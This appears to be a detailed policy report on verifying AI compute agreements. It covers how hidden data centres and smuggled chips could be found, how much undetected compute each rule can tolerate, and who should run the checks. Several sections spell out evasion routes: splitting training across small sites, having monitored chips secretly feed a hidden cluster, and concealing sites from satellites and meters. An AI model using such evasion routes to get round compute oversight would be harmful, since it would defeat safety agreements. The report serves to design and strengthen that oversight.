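Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, which would help the verifier. Inspectors could also interview many of the people able to advance the most capable models, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

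Scher lists 28 possible measures, several of which don't involve chips. For known AI companies, the most promising include using AI systems to read the companies' code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Inspectors would need to make sure that the AI saw all the code and that nobody could trick it. Inspectors could also review large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder for a secret project to test its discoveries on a monitored cluster.

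Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find secret projects. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do research without human experts.

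## Can undeclared chips be found?

Location checks, meters and network taps cover only the chips connected to them, so a state could pass every check and still have another 50,000 chips in a building it never declared. A verifier needs other evidence to find those, such as the building's appearance, its electricity use, records of chip sales or a tip from someone who works there.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of a compute agreement into three sub-problems:

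- **Preventing escape from the control regime:** no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition:** all new chips go to monitored facilities.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** the verifier finds existing chips that are outside the system.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already handle monitored facilities and the production of new chips, because each has a crude fallback. Inspectors could cut the power to a monitored facility, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make AI chips. Hidden facilities have no such fallback, because inspectors can't cut the power to a building they haven't found. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed pay more attention to monitored facilities than to hidden ones.

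### How small a site can be before it blends in

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a big power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Both become less distinctive as the site gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power use | Typical cooling | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Difficult to conceal, even on purpose |
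| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Resembles a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small would look odd. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would be harder to spot by its cooling, because 43% of US commercial buildings have the kind of air conditioning it would need.

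Electricity records are better at revealing large data centres than small ones. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws steady power day and night. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can look similar. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The number above 1 MW could be from about 1,325 to 30,000. A 100 kW load would not stand out among the millions of ordinary business customers in the United States alone.

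They conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

Over time, verifiers may have to look for smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. They also cite a 1.6-fold annual improvement in chips' performance per watt, so a workload that draws 10 MW today would draw about 1 MW in five years.

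### How good is the satellite evidence?

The 10 MW limit for satellite detection comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They don't say how many larger sites the sample included, and they acknowledge that their limit relies on a single analysis.

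Four misses are very little data, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

False alarms matter too when a verifier searches a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

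Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find large sites. They usually start with a lead, then look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. For instance, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

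Open sources can also reveal a good deal about some Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses evidence including satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computers.

Even a large site can lack visible cooling fans outside, the most obvious sign of a data centre. Amazon's standard data centre has none, but Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Twenty thousand Trainium2 chips would equal about 13,000 H100s, which is above the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites mostly detectable. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as data centres pack more power into the same space.

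### Counting the chips

A verifier could add up all the AI chips ever sold and subtract those with known owners, instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips worldwide, with 15.7 million of them traced to the company that owned them. Both figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly 25% of the world total.

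Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to unspecified owners in China and 3.4 million to other companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unexplained. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Most of the chips without a named owner probably belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, research laboratories, government-backed projects and firms that buy their own chips.

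But a million isn't a safe upper limit. Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips from chip makers' revenue, company disclosures, media reports and analysts' estimates. Its ownership data doesn't show where the chips are, so a company on the list could still be helping its government run a secret site. Small errors in the total also matter. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group corrected a mistake in how it counted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten thought might be unexplained.

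Finding the chips' locations is harder than finding their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures in which Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only 15% of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's database covers 99 data centres, mostly in the United States. It leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and many smaller ones, so the remaining capacity isn't necessarily hidden.

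Some of the chips without a known location are probably in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing. To account for undiscovered cases, the study assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It combines the result with a separate estimate based on the number of dealers in China and how much they sell.

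Customs records can also reveal missing hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference suggests large-scale smuggling, but investigators can't tell from it which servers went missing or where they are now.

### Following chips from the factory

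Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, with 5,000 chips and a power demand of about 6 MW at each, which is in the range Clymer's sample didn't cover. Developers are getting better at training models across distant sites, and Scher and Thiergart think a state would accept a 30% higher cost to avoid detection.

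Splitting the chips among 20 sites would also give the verifier more chances to find one. If the verifier had a 10% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

Most data centres don't do AI work, which is another problem with searching for them. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that other kinds of computing use more than 80% of data centres' power. Inspectors would spend much of their time in buildings without AI chips, and some of those buildings might house a government's classified networks.

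The factories are much easier to watch. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and also monitoring other stages of the supply chain with few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

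If this tracking worked, no new chips could reach a secret site, so the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. But that search would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the millions of chips already in use. They would start with each country's own declaration, which could leave some chips out.

Factory tracking also depends on production staying concentrated and on governments letting inspectors in. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. If Nvidia produced 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% of that would still be 400,000, enough for several very large clusters.

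Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. A secret factory would be more feasible if simpler chips were enough to break an agreement. They expect such a factory to be easier to find than the data centres using its chips.

### Suppliers, staff and inspections

Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' documents to look for hidden data centres. If a company with no known data centre ordered dozens of large chillers, for instance, investigators could ask where it had installed them. In the United States, Epoch AI often learns the number and size of a site's backup generators from its air-quality permit.

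Whistleblowers could reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside, such as a cluster inside a larger data centre. Small sites are harder to find this way too, because they employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

A treaty partner might need to follow up a lead with a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a site that the other side hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and news reports to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could also compare a building with its design plans to look for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar checks at nuclear facilities.

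Inspectors would still need leads. Ten teams that each visited one data centre a week would take about two and a half years to get through 1,325 sites and 58 years to get through 30,000.

### When a state hides a site on purpose

A state can interfere with much of this evidence. It controls its airspace and may also control the electricity records, building permits and customs data a verifier would want. It could generate a site's power without using the public grid. Satellites don't need the state's permission, but they show only the outside of a building. Epoch AI's methods would also be less effective against a secret project, which wouldn't announce its plans or publish its permits.

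Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers can't rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively concealing them. A site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain. Intelligence agencies might be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but they are unlikely to reveal the smallest size they can detect.

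### What each verifier can find out

Export officials can start with the seller's records. BIS can't search for chips once they are in China, but if 1,000 chips are missing, it can question the buyer without first finding them. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Epoch AI cites a news report that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Investigators can ask about the gap of about 50,000, although it doesn't prove that any of those chips went to China.

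A domestic regulator can use its legal powers to search a company's records and buildings. Scher and Thiergart think looking for data centres may be enough in less adversarial settings like domestic regulation.

A treaty partner has only some of these records and powers. The United States could use American companies' sales records to look for Nvidia chips in China, but it would have no such records for Huawei's chips. China would have a bigger problem, because five US companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and China can't demand to see their accounts. Each side would need the treaty to give it access to the other's factories, supplier records and suspect sites. Even then, either side might miss a site with 10,000 chips, so they would have to choose rules that would still work if the other side hid a cluster of that size.

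## How much undetected compute can each objective tolerate?

No verifier can account for every chip, so each objective needs an estimate of its tolerable undetected compute, the largest amount that someone could hide without defeating the rule's purpose. This amount can differ from the legal threshold. For example, if a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP as a precaution, but training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP breaks the treaty without causing the harm the treaty is meant to prevent.

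The tolerance is a good starting point for designing checks. A verifier that can tolerate 10,000 missing chips can concentrate on large buildings, while one that can tolerate only 100 has to track almost every server from the factory. Without a figure, engineers might keep improving a meter that is already accurate enough while a secret data centre hides far more compute than the meter misses.

Any verifier will miss some compute, and without a set tolerance it won't know whether the amount matters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to choose a cautious figure rather than none. It may also be better to keep the figure confidential, because cheaters could learn from a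 published tolerance how much compute they could hide.

### From hidden chips to a training run

The number of hidden chips matters less than what they can do before someone finds them:

**hidden FLOP = hidden chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds before discovery**

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand perform about 3 × 10²⁴ in the same time. Sixteen would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴.

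Proposed agreements set very different limits. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²². They would also ban groups of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this proposal with three others that specify limits. One would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. The other two, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would require a licence from 10²⁵ and ban training above 10²⁷.

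| Size of run | What proposed agreements would do above it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitor (one proposal) | 3 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban (one proposal) | 320 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban (one proposal) or license (two) | 3,200 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | No separate rule | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban (two proposals) | 320,000 | 80,000 |

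Even if a state spread a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP over a year, it would need a cluster that is difficult to hide. But 320 H100s draw only about as much power as an ordinary business, so nobody could enforce a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP by searching from outside. Scher and colleagues instead rely on tracking chips and consolidating them in monitored facilities. They chose a low limit partly because some models trained with only slightly more compute are already capable, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

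### Export controls: the diverted share

US export controls are meant to limit China's computing power. They don't ban any particular training run, so the useful measure is how much smuggled chips add to the country's total. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which attributes 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China. If the United States wanted smuggling to add no more than 5% to that number, it could tolerate up to 56,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

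BIS could overlook a few lost crates of servers, since 1,000 missing chips would use up less than 2% of this allowance. But the roughly 17,000 chips allegedly diverted in about three weeks in the Super Micro case would use up 30%, even if each was no faster than an H100. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, which is 12 times the allowance. Those chips make up 37% of China's computing power if the count of 1.12 million excludes them, and 59% if it includes them.

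The number of undetected chips that export controls can tolerate grows with a rival's lawful supply. If approved imports and Huawei's production doubled China's total, the same 5% tolerance would be 112,000 H100-equivalents. The controls would then be easier to enforce, but only because they would be achieving less.

### Domestic rules: what a company would risk

A domestic regulator can count on companies' fear of punishment, so the amount of undetected compute it can tolerate depends on how large a run a company could hide at a legal risk it would accept.

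In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log how they use their compute and publish the totals. They argue that with extra auditing, the error could stay at about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. Suppose this means that a developer with 500,000 H100-equivalents could mislabel the work of 30,000. Those chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, just below the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and nearly 4 × 10²⁶ in a year.

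If a developer with 20,000 chips mislabeled only 1,200 of them (6%), it could use those 1,200 to perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The same percentage error lets the largest companies hide the most compute, so a regulator would have to audit them more closely.

Whether a company would try also depends on the penalty. If a hidden run was worth $100 million to it, a fine of $600 million would deter it as long as the chance of discovery was more than one in six. The risk of a whistleblower might be enough to make the chance that high. A fine of $1 million wouldn't deter the company even if discovery was certain.

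The auditors also have to know about all the company's chips, because a company could get round almost any limit on the resources used for AI development by doing forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

### Treaties: the lead a cheater could gain

A state that cheats on a treaty wants to get ahead of its rival, so the amount of undetected compute a treaty can tolerate depends on how far ahead the state could get before being caught.

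Before any treaty slows progress, spending on training leading models grows about 3.5-fold a year, according to figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Each year, chips also do about 1.37 times as much work per dollar, and training algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these trends multiply the effectiveness of leading training runs by about 14 each year.

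Suppose two states limit training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of them secretly uses 10,000 H100s for a year. Its run could reach about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 13 times the limit. At the old pace, that is nearly a year's progress. The same calculation gives these leads for other cases:

| Hidden H100s | Lead if found after 90 days | Lead if found after a year | Lead if found after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
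| 1,000 | None | 1 month | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 5 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 15 months | 22 months | 25 months |

If each state could accept a six-month lead, the tolerance would be about 12,000 H100s if the verifier finds a hidden cluster within 90 days, but only 3,000 if it takes a year. A state might be able to conceal a site with 10,000 chips, which the verifier would have to find within a few months of the start of a training run. An early tip from a whistleblower could be as useful as better satellite images.

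A treaty also makes long secret runs more worthwhile. In a normal market, developers have little reason to train for more than about four and a half months, because a later run with a bigger budget, newer chips and better algorithms would overtake theirs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that this limit would rise to about two years if a treaty slowed progress.

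A treaty with a lower limit on training compute can tolerate less hidden compute. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁵, a state with 10,000 hidden H100s would gain only about a month's lead in a year, and a treaty that tolerated a six-month lead could allow 30,000. But every state could then train larger models, so the higher limit would be a mistake if training at 10²⁶ FLOP turned out to be dangerous.

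The honest state might also catch up quickly. If it still had 100,000 H100s, it could repeat the cheater's run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. Catching up would help little if the secret model had already done serious harm or was speeding up its owner's research. States that want to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model need a tolerance based on the compute that such a model requires, even if the model would give its owner only a small lead.

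### Better algorithms

That second kind of tolerance shrinks as algorithms improve. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, so a cheater needs 8,000 H100s for a year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, about 300 H100s could train it in the same time three years from now. If a treaty restricted research and efficiency improved by only 50% a year, the cheater would still need more than 2,300. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason.

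A tolerance based on the lead between two states changes less as algorithms improve. If both states can use the same improved algorithms, a hidden run 13 times the legal limit still uses 13 times as much compute as the largest legal run, although a secret breakthrough would add to the lead. The measure for export controls doesn't change either, because a better algorithm makes smuggled and legal chips alike more useful.

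### Training across many small sites

A developer can also split a training run across sites too small to require registration. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates this with at most 16 H100-equivalents per site and ordinary internet connections between sites. The hardware for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.6 million, compared with $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

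Those totals overstate how good the models would be. A small site doesn't have enough memory for a model of the ideal size, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is ideal. By the simulation's estimate, the $3.8 billion run would produce a model about as good as a well-planned run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one data centre. Developers sometimes choose to train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to use, so the real loss might be smaller. The figures for 10²⁶ FLOP are especially uncertain because the largest published run of the main type the simulation covers used only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

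The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, had proposed registering clusters by speed alone, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) suggests also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, which is as much as 16 H100s have. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Each extra site needs equipment, money and technicians, any of which might expose the operation.

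Limits on internet speed would probably help much less. A developer could disguise the traffic between sites or use a better connection, and governments could not realistically slow down the internet for everyone else. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends combining a chip registry with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

### When monitored chips help hidden ones

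The calculations so far assume that hidden chips work alone. A small hidden cluster could achieve much more if monitored chips secretly helped it.

Much of reinforcement learning is generating answers to be scored, which looks much like serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates answers on the 95% of its chips that are monitored, then uses a hidden 5% to train on the best ones. Training might continue almost as efficiently as before. Hiding 5% is plausible, since intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of about 15%.

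The analysis identifies three remedies, any one of which would probably stop this with current algorithms:

- The verifier confirms that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory on monitored chips.
- The operator erases the chips' memory every few minutes, so a secret model can't stay there.
- The verifier reruns outputs so accurately that hidden data could make up less than 0.01% of the traffic. Prototypes left room for about 1%.

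The first would be hard to achieve with a power meter. Kimpson and colleagues' lowest bound on hidden work was 5.9%, and it required a clock-speed reading that no trusted method can yet provide. The analysis's author later became more optimistic about measuring memory use and rerunning outputs, and thought researchers would probably build prototypes within months. Developers would probably need at least a year to find algorithms that evade any of the remedies, if they could find them at all, but AI systems doing much of the research might find them sooner.

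### What Plan A would require

Plan A is a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released it on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and hold off superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The group recommends this course but does not predict that governments will take it.

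The plan depends on monitoring nearly all chips, because anyone with enough unmonitored ones could use the published methods. It would first allow only inference on monitored chips and permit verified training later (Lui, 2026, *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*). Lui warns against relying mainly on the first stage, although checking that a training run stays within a FLOP limit is arguably harder than checking that chips run only inference.

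The AI Futures Project thinks governments might, at best, leave only 0.1% of the world's compute unmonitored. A July 2026 assessment of the plan used that share to work out how strict the other checks should be. Slowing secret training on the monitored 99.9% by a factor of 1,000 would leave those chips able to do about as much of it as the hidden 0.1%. Slowing them further would achieve little, because the hidden chips would then do most of the secret training.

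The assessment, by a non-specialist, could not confirm that any of the proposed checks would reach that goal:

- Limiting the connections between racks might slow training only about tenfold, based on a rough extrapolation from a much smaller model.
- Erasing a rack's memory would help, but in an early test it took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.
- Rerunning samples on the verifier's own computers looked more promising. The verifier would still need a reliable way to tell whether a program was training a model, and its computers might leak the operator's secrets.
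- Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing the model, would protect those secrets. Producing one took over a million times as long as the original computation, so the verifier could ask for proofs of only a tiny random sample.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres until the tools were ready. The shutdown would prevent monitored chips from helping a hidden cluster, but governments would have to give up the services those chips provide.

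Even the best case would leave a lot of compute undetected. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and 0.1% of that is about 20,000. A single project that controlled all 20,000 could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

### Will any tolerance last?

New figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have made this more pressing. Its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on 4 December 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), by a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes the article as saying that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less.

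About 8,000 H100s could perform that much computation in a year, and a verifier couldn't rule out a concealed site of that size. backslashN worries that unmonitored compute may already be dangerous or may soon become so. Another user replied that secret projects look easier than was assumed in Plan A, so a pause couldn't last as long. A hidden project would also need Anthropic's methods, which Plan A would require the company to publish.

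A third user, Vladimir Nesov, disagreed with the gloomier reading. The statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that one of them used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although newer methods might reduce that to 10²⁶. Nesov thinks the effect on compute agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which can't be determined from the Anthropic figure.

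Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds are lowered, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* is more optimistic that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections together could still expose a network of small sites. That seems plausible for the thousands of sites that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would require today, but it is much less plausible if better algorithms let a few dozen sites do the same job.

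Measuring something other than FLOP might help with declared models. Kaplan discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Better algorithms lower the loss without more compute, so a limit on loss would catch improvements that a FLOP limit misses. Kaplan sees drawbacks in such a limit, and a verifier can't measure the loss of a model it doesn't know about.

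A tolerance based on a share of compute or a lead over a rival can therefore remain useful for a long time. One meant to prevent every dangerous model from being built would probably last only a few years unless states also slowed research. Members of a treaty with that goal should recalculate the tolerance at least once a year. At a threefold annual improvement, a limit of 8,000 hidden chips would have to fall below 900 within two years, far fewer than anyone can reliably detect today.

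## Who should run the checks?

Even a reliable check for missing chips is useful only if somebody reads the results and acts on them. The verifier's work has at least five parts, and a different organisation could do each one.

### Five jobs

| Job | What a dishonest or careless holder could do |
|---|---|
| Keep the signing keys | Forge a chip's identity, approve altered firmware or issue licences to barred users |
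| Operate the servers or sensors | Falsify the readings for every chip that reports to them |
| Hold the list of where chips should be | Remove missing chips from the list, or leak customers' locations |
| Judge anomalies | Accept a smuggler's excuse, or treat an honest failure as a violation |
| Act on violations | Ignore them, or punish some countries and overlook others |

An organisation that did all five jobs could hide its mistakes or favour a customer without anyone else noticing. The jobs are fairly easy to separate for location checks. A landmark server needs only a chip's public key, so Nvidia could go on certifying its chips while another organisation ran the servers. That operator could still lie about how long a reply took, so a regulator might want two operators that sometimes ping the same chips.

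### The chip maker

Nvidia already does some of this work, since it holds the signing keys and provides the location software. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD also set up the landmark network. That is probably the quickest way to start, since the chip makers have to write the firmware anyway.

A chip maker would have to report its own customers. Nvidia has already been paid for a diverted chip, and it could lose the next order by reporting the customer. If Nvidia ran the servers, it could also become liable for a reseller's smuggling, because it would find it harder to say it didn't know. That risk might lead Nvidia to act sooner, or it might give the company a reason to define "anomaly" narrowly.

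CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants a single body to keep track of the chips, and that body would be responsible for reporting any that weren't where they should be. If owners reported on their own chips instead, a front company would be responsible for reporting its own smuggling.

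CSET names BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties as candidates to keep the list of chip owners. BIS looks like the best choice. A chip designer may know only the first buyer, and Nvidia has no records of AMD's sales, whereas BIS can see export filings for both companies. BIS would still need foreign governments and resellers to report later sales, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that all of them would.

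### The regulator

BIS also has the legal power, which no private company has, to refuse licences, demand records from exporters and fine those who break the rules. But it is short of staff. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and makes about 1,500 checks a year on users across all types of controlled product. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit which found that officials weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

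The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, which has to pay for all of the agency's work, not just its work on AI chips. Software could save some staff time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online platform that would compare exporters' checks on their customers with licences and shipping records, then flag any that were missing or didn't match. BIS officers would review the high-risk cases and decide what to do.

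### Private auditors

IAPS proposes that private companies do most of the inspecting. Under the scheme Grunewald describes, BIS would exempt certain exports from the licence requirement if the importer hired an accredited auditor, or would require the importer to hire one as a condition of the licence. BIS would approve each auditor's plan. The auditor would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely, then report any evidence of a violation. BIS could penalise an auditor that didn't carry out its plan.

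Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. If the million chips were split equally among 140 sites and auditors picked sites at random, those 420 visits over six months would give each site a 95% chance of at least one visit. Auditors would need to make many more visits if the chips were spread over thousands of small sites. They would also have to be able to tell real chips from replicas.

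The inspection scheme would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005% of their purchase price. With 840 inspections a year, each would cost about $3,000, which seems low for a visit to a data centre abroad. Even if each inspection cost ten times as much, the scheme would cost $25 per chip each year.

Using private auditors would let BIS expand its checks without hiring hundreds of inspectors, and a data centre might admit an accounting firm more readily than a US official. Saving money is a lesser reason, because BIS could easily afford inspections at that price. Grunewald thinks three BIS staff could set up the scheme in two to five months and 6 to 14 could run it, but calls these figures highly uncertain.

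Audits are weaker when the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports a violation may lose a client, and an importer with something to hide will look for a lenient one. In the Super Micro case, a manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways of sourcing auditors at a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations at its suppliers. The closest equivalent for chips would be inspectors employed by BIS, although a study of one clothing brand's suppliers is only indirect evidence.

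BIS could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor itself and collecting the fee from the importer. It could also revisit a few of the sites, for example 5% of 840 inspections, or 42 visits a year, which even a small agency could manage. Grunewald would also let manufacturers apply to be auditors, but a chip maker inspecting its own customers would have the same conflict of interest as one running the servers.

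Auditors also need information that doesn't come from the company they are auditing. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are essentially self-declarations, and a smuggler won't fill one in truthfully. Export filings would be a better source, but the government keeps them confidential, so BIS would have to give the auditors access.

### The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire

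In the United States, outside audits are also becoming part of domestic AI oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

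- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The standards are for the companies' own controls, which are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The list of deadlines has no standards for the auditors' work, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing it. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the auditor has the same reason to please its client as one hired by a chip importer.

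These auditors will monitor model safety, and the published deadlines don't require them to check how much compute a company used for training. A regulator could add that check by having them review training records and chip inventories. It would also have to set rules on the auditors' independence, as Illinois has done for the audits it will require from 2028, and decide for itself whether a company had broken the law.

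### One inspectorate or two

China wouldn't accept the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the judge of whether the United States is complying with a treaty. Only an international body might be credible to both countries and to others, but no such body exists for compute.

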